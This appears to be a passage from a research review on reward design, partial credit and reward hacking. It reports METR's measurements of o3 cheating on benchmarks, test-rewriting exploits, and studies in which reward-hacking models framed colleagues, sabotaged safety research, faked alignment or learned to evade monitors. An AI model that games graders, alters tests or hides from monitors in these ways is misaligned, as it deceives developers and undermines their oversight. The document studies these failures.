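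METR found such behaviour in 0.7% of o3's runs on HCAST, a large collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, so the rate there was at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, o3 eventually tried to cheat in every run. These figures come from an early version of o3, but METR saw similar results with the released version.

Many HCAST tasks have only two possible scores, but they also differ from RE-Bench tasks in other ways, so comparing the two sets doesn't establish that finer scores encourage cheating. In RE-Bench, the model could see the entire scoring function, which made cheating easier and may have drawn the model's attention to that option. METR adds that the RE-Bench tasks may be harder, and that it ran the model on them with different software than it used for HCAST.

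The type of score also affects how easy cheating is to detect. On RE-Bench, METR could look for scores that seemed too good to be true. This doesn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1 and a cheat's perfect score looks the same as an honest one. METR therefore had another language model read the HCAST runs and flag suspicious ones, which people then checked. METR also tried both methods on runs by an older model. Together the methods found five cases, but checking for high scores missed two of them and the language model missed one. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher than METR's figures.

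METR contrasts these models with the CoastRunners agent, which had no general knowledge of boats or races and couldn't have known what its designers wanted. After o3 proposed one of its tricks, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently answered that its actions did follow the user's intention. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, or to solve the task in the intended way, the instructions made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs.

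The models weren't being trained during these tests, so the scores couldn't reinforce anything. METR takes the behaviour as evidence that the models had learned to cheat during earlier training, on tasks that were probably similar. (What such training does to a model's behaviour elsewhere is a separate question, which experiments have begun to address.)

METR removes the successful cheats it finds from its published results. For training, it suggests using a monitor to find exploits and then fixing the scoring function. Penalising the model whenever the monitor catches it cheating is more tempting but riskier, because the model may learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses. METR cites OpenAI experiments in which this happened.

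### What potential-based shaping would have prevented

Potential-based shaping can remove the incentive to collect the same intermediate reward repeatedly. It can't correct a task reward that accepts the wrong outcome.

| Case | Would it have helped? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Circling bicycle | Yes | Riding away costs what riding closer earned |
| Vibrating soccer robot | Yes | Losing contact costs what touching the ball earned |
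| CoastRunners boat | Only with a reward for finishing | Without one, every attempt would have the same return |
| Flipped Lego brick | Partly | Flipping would earn nothing overall, but the agent might still learn it first |
| Moved table | No | The task reward itself accepts the result |
| Altered tests | No | The agent can change the score directly |

The bicycle case has some experimental support. Harutyunyan and colleagues compared a plain bonus with its potential-based form on a grid version of Randløv and Alstrøm's task, simplified from the original, and only the plain bonus led agents into a loop. Behboudian and colleagues found an error in Harutyunyan's method, but it doesn't affect a simple potential based on distance to the goal.

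Changing the reward formula would not be enough to make the boat finish the race. If a designer used the number of targets hit so far as the potential and set it to zero when the race ended, the boat would lose everything it had earned from the targets, whether it had stayed in the lagoon or finished. The designer would also have to add a reward for finishing to give the agent a reason to prefer it.

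The flipped brick is a mixed case because the height condition was only an intermediate reward, and flipping the brick didn't earn the separate reward for the finished stack. If the height had counted only as a potential, a policy that flipped the brick and stopped would have had a lower return than one that stacked it. But flipping would still have been the easiest way to raise the potential, and an agent that had never stacked the bricks would have had little incentive to do anything else. If the height had been the definition of success, shaping wouldn't have helped at all.

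Potential-based shaping might not have fixed the arm that kept holding the brick. Stacking would have been the best policy, but releasing the brick could still have lowered the potential just before the stack was complete. A better potential would rise steadily through the whole movement, including the release.

### All-or-nothing tests have loopholes too

The default reward for the moved-table task is all-or-nothing, although the case is often grouped with failures of partial credit. The check on GenProg's repair of a sorting program was also all-or-nothing. It tested only whether the output was in sorted order, and GenProg made the program return an empty list every time.

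A model that can rewrite its grader gets full marks whether the grader gives partial credit or only pass/fail, so cases of altered tests aren't evidence against partial credit in particular. Consistent with this, Wong and colleagues found no significant difference in reward hacking between the two kinds of reward.

Partial credit can still add weaknesses. Each intermediate condition is one more thing the designer can get wrong, as Popov and colleagues did with the grasp. An intermediate reward that the agent can receive more than once may also create a loop, which a single reward at the end of an episode can't do. For the bicycle and the soccer robot, anyone can work out that the behaviour increases the return, so the intermediate reward is a convincing explanation even without a comparison run.

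### Why the cases give no rate

It is much harder to say how often partial credit causes such failures. Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples by 2020 and call these behaviours common. But *Specification gaming examples in AI*, which introduced the list, limits it to behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". Readers can submit more cases through a public form, but the list leaves out projects in which an intermediate reward worked as intended, so the number of cases can't be turned into a rate. Many entries also come from evolutionary algorithms or simulator bugs and have nothing to do with partial credit.

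Retelling has changed some details. Randløv and Alstrøm wrote that their bicycle circled the starting point, but in the list it circles the goal. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* likewise describes small circles that earned reward for being near the goal. It also attributes the boat's score to crashing into obstacles, while OpenAI wrote that the points came from targets and mentioned the crashes as mishaps. These errors matter to a designer because a reward for being near a goal and a reward for moving towards it fail for different reasons and need different corrections.

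Most of the reports also lack a comparison with another reward. OpenAI didn't describe a second boat trained on finishing the race, so readers can't tell from its account whether such an agent would have finished or learned nothing. Popov and colleagues did make this comparison, and the all-or-nothing reward failed unless the agent could start partway through the task. METR reports rates, but only for one model on METR's own tasks, and it didn't give the same tasks both graded and all-or-nothing scores.

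## Surveys and user studies of how people design rewards

Booth and colleagues surveyed people about how they design rewards and also watched people design them. Of the 24 expert practitioners surveyed, 92% had designed their latest reward by trial and error, writing a reward, training an agent on it and adjusting the reward until the agent behaved well. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites the same survey as finding that 89% considered their own rewards sub-optimal.

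Designers who choose rewards by trial and error see the results of each reward for only one algorithm, one set of training choices and a limited amount of training. Booth and colleagues therefore tested whether a reward that works in one setting also works in others.

### Rewards that work in only one setting

Their test task, Hungry Thirsty, is a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. In each of 200 steps, the agent can move, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The agent's true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry. The reward function assigns a number to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

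Booth and colleagues chose each number from nine values between −1 and 1, then dropped combinations that obviously favoured staying at the water, which left 5,196 rewards. They trained Q-learning agents on each reward, ten times per setting, and ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores. They compared rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

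The correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.12 between discount factors of 0.99, 0.8 and 0.5, and the correlation between two learning rates was 0.11. The correlation between discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, which means that these two settings rank a pair of rewards in the same order only about 53.5% of the time, ignoring ties.

Some disagreement is unsurprising, because changing the discount factor can change which policy a reward favours. But the correlation was about as low when the learning rate changed, which doesn't affect which policy a reward favours. Chance probably lowers the correlations too, since ten runs give only a rough average and many of the rewards are similar. But the largest differences were real. In 1,000 further runs, one reward led to an average true score of about 12,600 with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 94,300 with 0.8, out of a possible 400,000.

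Booth and colleagues also compared four algorithms on 107 expert-written rewards. The correlation between PPO and a similar method, A2C, was 0.25, while correlations for the other five pairs ranged from −0.08 to 0.13. For both PPO and A2C, the best of the 107 rewards was the task's own measure, which is 1 when the agent is not hungry and 0 when it is.

### What 30 experts wrote

The experts came from four US research universities, and most were doctoral students. Each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry Thirsty, with a bonus for the ten best agents. They tried about four rewards on average. All but one added partial credit or penalties to the task's own measure, although every available algorithm could learn without them.

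Booth and colleagues later retested all these rewards with three standard algorithms. Twenty-two participants had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had passed over a reward that did clearly better with at least one of the algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with an algorithm called DDQN and submitted one that scored 1,031.

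The 68% figure depends on a lenient definition of overfitting. "Clearly better" meant a lead of 20,000 steps without hunger over 5,000 episodes, an average of four steps per 200-step episode. A lead with one of the three algorithms was enough, so the count can include people whose final reward was the better choice with the other two.

To remove the effects of training, Booth and colleagues also calculated the best policy for each submitted reward, using the participant's own discount factor, and checked whether that policy achieved the highest possible true score. It did for 25 of the 30 rewards when food and water were in adjacent corners, but for only 14 when they were in opposite corners, so 53% of the experts had written a reward whose best policy wasn't the intended one. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained an agent, so someone who saw mostly easy layouts had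 little chance of noticing the problem.

### Grading moments that the learner adds up

Participants talked through their decisions as they worked, and 83% described weighing how good each state was. Participant 25, for example, thought it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty and worst to be both, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. The table compares the resulting reward with the task's own measure and with the best reward that Singh, Lewis and Barto found for a version of the task in 2009:

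| Agent's state | Task's own measure | Participant 25 | Singh, Lewis and Barto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −1.0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 0.3 | −0.01 |
| Thirsty, not hungry | 1 | −0.35 | 1.0 |
| Neither | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Participant 25's numbers are plausible grades for single moments. But the learner adds them up, so the 0.3 for quenching thirst becomes a bonus that the agent can collect for as long as it stays at the water. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on a 4 × 4 grid, and the agent gets thirsty only after eating for ten steps:

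| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk to the food, hungry but not thirsty | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eat | 10 | 1.0 | 10.0 |
| Walk back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Whole trip | 28 | 0.13 on average | 3.7 |

If the agent instead stays at the water and drinks for 28 steps, it earns up to 8.4. Even if it were thirsty a tenth of the time, it would earn about 4.8. The best policy is therefore to drink forever and never eat, which gives a true score of zero. Actual trips earn even less than the table's figures, because the agent gets thirsty on the way to the food 61% of the time and has to turn back.

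The dish robot that waited with four dishes on the shelf had the same incentive. Singh, Lewis and Barto's reward avoids this incentive by making both hungry states slightly negative. Drinking still raises the agent's reward, but the agent receives -0.01 for each step it waits at the water.

Only 30% of the participants mentioned that rewards accumulate, and knowing this didn't always prevent mistakes. Participant 23 warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would keep the agent at the water, yet submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for that state. With food and water in opposite corners, the agent's best policy under this reward was to stay at the water. Knox asks whether the word "reward" contributes to such mistakes.

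### Published rewards for autonomous driving

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that used reinforcement learning to drive cars and studied ten of them closely, mostly by corresponding with the researchers who wrote them. They developed eight sanity checks for rewards. Failing any of the first four indicates a flaw in the reward, while failing any of the other four is only a warning.

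| What to check for | Finding or example |
|---|---|
| Shaping rewards without a safety guarantee | 13 of 19 papers used shaping rewards, and none of the eight studied closely discussed a guarantee |
| Attempts ranked differently from how people would rank them | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Too much tolerance of risk | All 9 rewards accepted far more crashes than people do |
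| Loopholes that an agent can learn | One car kept to the centre of the track when another line was faster |
| Missing outcomes | Example: ignoring passengers' comfort |
| Outcomes counted twice | Example: penalising both collisions and repair costs |
| Trial-and-error design | All 8 research teams that described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | 9 of 10 papers |

The third check asks how often a car could crash before the reward favoured leaving it parked. With the earlier example's rewards of 10 for a successful trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash, driving and parking are equally good when the probability of success, p, satisfies

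10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

This gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. If a full trip is 10 km, the car covers 55 km per crash, counting the half-trip that ends in the crash. A reward with these values would favour driving over parking even if the car crashed every 56 km.

None of the nine rewards that allowed this calculation required safer driving than the estimated record of a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. Even the strictest would have approved of a car that crashed 2,000 times as often. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world safety standards don't apply.)

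A designer might defend a small crash penalty as a training aid, because an inexperienced agent that faces a large one may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than Knox and colleagues' checks, but considers some of them impractical to do by hand for a task this complex.

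The driving review supports Booth and colleagues' findings with a very different kind of evidence, although the two teams share some members. But it covers research systems, so it doesn't show how companies design rewards for cars on public roads.

### Helping designers compare whole attempts

If people are better at judging attempts than at choosing numbers, software can use their judgments to check a reward. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose an alignment score for this. A person compares pairs of attempts, and the software checks whether the reward ranks each pair the same way. Without ties, the score is

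(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

If the reward agrees with the person on five of six pairs, the score is 4/6, or about 0.67.

In a user study, 11 practitioners tried to choose the better of two rewards for the Hungry Thirsty task. The rewards came from Booth and colleagues' study or were rescaled versions of rewards from it. Participants chose correctly 65% of the time when they saw only the rewards, and 93% to 95% when they also saw the alignment scores. These scores used a ranking of attempts by the task's true measure, so participants had better information than a designer with an unreliable ranking would have.

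Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, asked 11 practitioners to set eight reward weights for a simulated moon lander. The resulting agents landed on the pad 63% of the time when their designers had seen alignment scores and 20% when they hadn't. The two groups had only six and five members, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the scores adjusted the weights 44 times on average, only slightly fewer than the 50 times for those who didn't. Yu and colleagues' test-driven method avoids this tuning by learning the reward from comparisons.

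These studies all concern agents that act step by step in games or simulations, and Booth and colleagues surveyed practitioners before language-model training became common. Designers can also make the mistake of grading single moments when they train language models, if they reward each reasoning step or tool call separately.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now write reward code. An early success was Eureka, which used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated robot tasks in 2023. Its rewards beat those written by experts on 83% of the tasks, with an average improvement of 52% on a normalised scale. But GPT-4's first attempts were often poor. For each task, Eureka generated up to 400 rewards, more than most people could try, then trained agents on those that ran and used the results to guide revisions. Eureka evaluated agents by the task's true measure, so a reward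 that led them to collect bonuses instead of doing the task would have scored badly. It also used a single learning algorithm, so its rewards may suit that algorithm better than others.

*When LLM Reward Design Fails* compares rewards written by a person with ones written by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In the revised version, the model saw how agents performed in short training runs and rewrote its reward up to three times. The table shows success rates on five of the grid tasks:

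| Task | No added reward | Person | Model, first attempt | Model, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 100.0% | 58.3% | 97.6% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 29.2% | 31.2% | 86.7% |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1% | 18.9% | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 63.1% | 38.2% | 54.4% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 17.7% | 19.9% | 23.3% |

The model's first attempts were unreliable, and on the last two tasks agents did best with no added reward. In DoorKey-8×8, where the agent must find a key, open a door and reach a goal, one reward gave 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles and succeeded only about 5% of the time. The experts made the same mistake. Moving forward is usually a good sign, but 50 such steps earn as much as a completion reward of 1.

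Newer models and fuller instructions produced much better first attempts. Claude Opus 5's rewards led to success rates of 91.1% on DoorKey-8×8 and 84.2% on KeyCorridor, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's led to 99.5% and 62.7%. The instructions warned against rewards that accumulate, so these results don't show whether the models would have avoided that mistake without the warning.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, tested how well Gemini 3 could write reward functions without seeing any training results. They used the traffic, insulin and pandemic simulations from Pan and colleagues, with two true rewards for each. In one version of the test, they gave the model a very detailed description of the true reward, based on its code. They measured how similarly the written and true rewards ranked 500 attempts, on a scale from −1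 to 1.

For traffic, agreement was perfect when the goal was speed alone, but only 0.17 when the goal also included safe distances between cars. For insulin, it was 0.84 for a goal based on cost and the risk of death, and 0.21 for one that put health risks first. The test had no human designers for comparison, but it shows that a detailed description doesn't guarantee that the model will write a reward that ranks attempts correctly.

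Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also had the model compare whole attempts. The model chose a few measurable quantities, such as the share of people in critical condition, then judged pairs of imaginary attempts by their totals for these quantities. Software fitted the weights to the model's choices. With the detailed descriptions, this method raised agreement from 0.21 to 0.84 on the health-focused insulin goal, but only from 0.17 to 0.20 on the traffic goal that included safe distances.

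## Experiments on what agents carry into new situations

After training, an agent acts on the policy it learned and no longer receives rewards. Suppose the dish robot received 0.2 for each dish on the shelf and now works in a kitchen where dishes belong in a cupboard. Whether it still heads for the shelf depends on what it learned from the reward, which can't be determined from its training scores.

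An agent may do the wrong thing in a new situation because of either of two failures. The reward may have been wrong, as when partial credit favours a robot that always leaves one dish on the floor. Or the reward may have been right, but the agent learned to pursue something that merely coincided with it during training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) explains how to tell the two apart. An agent with a wrong reward still scores well on that reward, while an agent with a misgeneralised goal scores badly on the reward it was trained on. The agent with a misgeneralised goal still acts skilfully, which distinguishes it from an agent whose skills have failed in the new situation.

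### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment by Langosco and colleagues uses CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, so there was no partial credit. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. After training the agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, they moved the coin to random places within reach. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

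The share of coins collected is a poor measure of this failure, because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later version of the experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. That small lead may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues instead counted how often agents reached the end without the coin, and compared this with how often they would have missed an invisible coin. Their agents missed the real coin less often, so they may not have ignored it completely.

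Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was also enough, and that agents trained this way could find coins anywhere.

The agent's critic, the network that estimates how good each state is, had learned something different from its policy. It gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there, and the highest when the agent was just in front of the wall. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The critic would therefore have given the wrong idea of what the agent would do.

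The reward in CoinRun matched the completion condition exactly, so a designer can't prevent goal misgeneralisation just by avoiding partial credit. Partial credit might still make it worse. An obvious partial-credit reward in this game would be for moving right, which would directly train the tendency these agents picked up by accident.

### When a means becomes an end

In another of the experiments, Keys and Chests, an agent in a maze earned a reward for each chest it opened. Opening a chest used up a key, and collecting keys earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen,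 which only showed what it was carrying.

Policy-gradient training can produce this behavior. When keys are scarce, picking one up nearly always leads to an opened chest, so the update makes approaching keys more likely. Extra keys are never a waste of time during training, so no update teaches the agent to stop collecting them. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys may also be easier to learn because it happens more often than opening chests. A bonus for each key would plausibly strengthen the same tendency sooner, and even in attempts that never reached a chest, but their experiment didn't include one.

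Language models can show a similar attraction without any training on the task. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent picked up a useless key in 17% of attempts, and suggests that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

An agent that pursues a means instead of the goal can also be following its reward correctly, like the dish robot that waited with four dishes on the shelf. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that a little credit for an intermediate step can cause this. Suppose that reaching a goal gives a reward of 100, the step just before it gives −1, and the agent then needs 100 steps on average to get back to that step. Repeating this cycle earns 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. If the designer gives the intermediate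 step a reward of 5 instead of −1, the cycle earns about 1.03 per step, but staying at the intermediate step earns 5 per step. By the true reward, the agent that stays there loses 1 at every step, which is the worst possible result.

A designer can create this problem without writing any partial credit, by learning the reward from people's preferences. People who compare short clips of behaviour tend to prefer the clip that ends in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under some conditions, a reward learned from these choices gives credit for reaching promising positions as if they were the goal.

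### What an earlier reward leaves behind

An agent may keep pursuing what used to earn it partial credit after a designer removes that credit partway through training. The nearest test of this is in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026). The agents first learned to reach one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. Most then trained for another three million steps with a different goal. Brown and Young put each of 108 agents in mazes with two objects, 100 times for each of 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first.

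Agents still favoured features of the first goal after the second stage, even when those features no longer earned anything. Brown and Young explain this with a small model in which each feature has a value and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. In a simplified version, all features are equally easy to learn, values start at zero and the level is 4:

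| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |

In the last row, the red ring already has a value of 2 when the second stage begins, because it is red. It needs only 2 more, so red and ring gain 1 each. The value of the cross doesn't change, because nothing in the second stage gives the agent a reason to avoid crosses. The real agents showed the same effects: old values persisted, and a repeated feature grew stronger and limited how much value the new one gained.

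This suggests a risk in schedules that start with partial credit and then switch away from it, like the one that worked on Sun and colleagues' factory puzzles. Removing a reward may not remove the tendency it created unless later training includes situations where that tendency hurts performance. The evidence is indirect, though, because Brown and Young replaced one goal with another, whereas partial credit rewards part of the same task. They also trained each agent only once, and a version of their model that ignored the order of the stages predicted the agents' choices almost as well.

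### Is reward a target or a reinforcer?

Predictions about partial credit depend on what reward does to an agent. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues against the view that a sufficiently capable agent will usually come to represent the reward and seek it. In policy-gradient training, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin. The robot may later work out that the button changes its network, but it has never been rewarded for thinking about the button, so it has no particular reason to press it.

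The two views predict different things once an agent has learned from partial credit:

| New situation | If reward only strengthened tendencies | If the agent seeks reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns that partial credit has ended | It continues with the intermediate step | It drops the step unless the step helps to earn something else |
| There is an easier way to get the credit | It ignores this unless it resembles what worked before | It takes the easier way |
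| Nobody is scoring | It follows the same tendencies | Its behaviour is hard to predict |

Turner doesn't rule out reward-seeking, because if an agent already acts on thoughts about reward, training can strengthen those thoughts too. He also says he hadn't analysed how starting from a pretrained language model would change the argument. This matters because such a model has been trained on text about graders and can reason about them before it acts.

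Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether language models act on what they believe a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on machine-written articles, memos and other documents. One copy's documents claimed that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

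| Version of OpenAI's o3, before any safety training | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise if the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the copies grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. On 14 sets of coding tasks, the late version also tended to follow the grader's supposed taste in programming style more than the early version did, though how much more varied between sets. Højmark and colleagues found a larger effect in GPT-OSS-120B, whose average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 points after training that taught it to exploit its tests.

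These results are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a language model more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader. They don't refute Turner's account of the mechanism, since training may have produced this sensitivity by strengthening thoughts about graders that had led to reward. But they make it unsafe to assume that language models acquire only habits. For a model this sensitive, the designer has to consider both what earned partial credit and what the model believes will earn it.

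### Whether learned cheating spreads

Several studies have asked whether a model that learns to exploit its scoring also starts to misbehave in other ways. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models to imitate conversations in which an assistant exploited the way its work was scored. Many of the tasks had nothing to do with computers. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, the models then exploited scoring in new tasks, including more realistic ones, and used worse exploits. Some models, but not all, also became misaligned in other ways. Because the models learned by imitation, their training involved no reward.

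In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic told a model about a few exploits, either through machine-written documents or through hints in the prompt. They then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the exploits worked. One exploit ended the program with a success signal before any test ran. Another returned an object that counted as equal to any expected answer. The model learned to cheat, and it did worse on all six tests of other misconduct, which included sabotaging safety research, helping malicious users and pretending to accept its developers' aims.

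Telling the model during training that the exploits were acceptable largely prevented this spread, even though the model still learned to use them. Researchers call this *inoculation prompting*. It likely works because using a permitted exploit doesn't train the model to do what it believes is forbidden. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes inoculation prompting as the most reliable remedy in the Anthropic study. Preventing the cheating and adding varied safety training also worked.

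Later attempts to reproduce these results disagree:

| Study | Models | Did other misconduct increase? | Effect of permitting exploits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study | Claude | Yes, on every test | Largely prevented it |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama-3.3-70B | Yes | Largely prevented it |
| Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS, two sizes each | Inconsistently | No clear benefit |
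| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120B | Almost not at all | Not tested, but forbidding them made no difference |

Jose and Stastny trained their model on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, and combined ten measures of misconduct into one score, where higher is worse. In five runs without permission to cheat, the models that learned to cheat scored between 0.25 and 0.36. When the prompt gave permission, scores were close to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

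They also tried giving the model permission to cheat before reinforcement learning, by training it on about 56,000 documents that described exploits as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of cheating, even when challenged in debate. But after reinforcement learning it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than in any run without the documents. A model's stated opinion of a behaviour is therefore a poor guide to what it will learn from being rewarded for it.

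Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, found that their models cheated reliably, but the effects on other behaviour were much less consistent. In their two runs with a small Olmo model that had learned about the exploits from documents, the average rate of misconduct was 12.8% and 10.0%. Much of this came from one test, in which an assistant at a trading firm could expand its own role by framing a human colleague for breaking the law. The model framed the colleague in 65% of attempts in one run and 39% in the other. The comparison model, which trained on the same tasks with the exploits disabled, had also drifted towards misconduct, so cheating explains only part of these rates. They also tested inoculation prompting by training one model with each of six prompts. On two of the tests, the models with the highest rates had been given permission to cheat, but with only one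 run per prompt, this could easily be chance.

Yudelson and Ivanov's result is the clearest contrary evidence. They gave their models no documents or hints, and used more varied tasks that needed many different exploits, which the models discovered by themselves. GPT-OSS-120B often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, and it replaced the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. Cheating carried over to some new tasks, mostly in programming, but scores on Anthropic's six tests of misconduct stayed near zero. The models also did not become worse when the prompt called cheating profoundly unsafe and they learned to do it anyway, which is hard to reconcile with the usual explanation of inoculation prompting.

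The choice of models doesn't fully explain the difference, because both became broadly misaligned when they imitated insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that varied exploits may teach a set of tricks instead of a general identity as a cheater, or that documents about cheating lead a model to associate it with bad character. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too weak. The narrower finding that cheating carries over to some new tasks has more support, since *Countdown-Code* (2026) also reports it.

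### An experiment on partial credit itself

None of these studies isolates the effect of partial credit. The reinforcement-learning studies of cheating compared tasks with and without working exploits, rather than graded and all-or-nothing rewards. Golechha and colleagues gave up to a fifth of the reward for correct formatting, but they also did this in the comparison runs. The travel-planning experiments varied how finely the reward was graded, but they measured how well the models answered factual questions, not which goals they pursued.

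Keys and Chests would be a good place to start. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, in which adding a reward for keys barely changes the best behaviour, and levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, in which it leads to long detours. An experimenter could train agents on the first kind of level with four rewards:

- a reward for chests only
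- the same reward plus a fixed bonus for each key
- the same bonus, removed halfway through training
- a potential-based reward for keys, with the potential set to zero at the end of each episode.

The agents would then play the second kind of level without further training, and the experimenter would count how many of the seven surplus keys each agent collected before it opened the last chest. Agents trained on chests alone would be the baseline, since Langosco and colleagues' agents collected too many keys without any bonus. Agents with a permanent bonus would probably collect more, but they would only be following their reward. The other two groups are more informative because their rewards give them no lasting incentive to collect surplus keys. If they collected more than the baseline group, partial credit would have had a lasting effect on their behavior. Each reward would need many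 training runs, and the agents would have to be equally good at opening chests before the test.

For language models, an experimenter could train some models with rewards for the share of tests their programs pass and others with rewards only for passing every test, on tasks with and without working exploits. One reward may produce more cheating than the other, so a fair experiment would compare saved versions of the models that cheat equally often. Højmark and colleagues' method could then show why a model still does partial work. If the model comes to believe, from documents, that the grader no longer gives partial credit, it should stop doing partial work if it was seeking reward and continue if it was acting from a trained habit.
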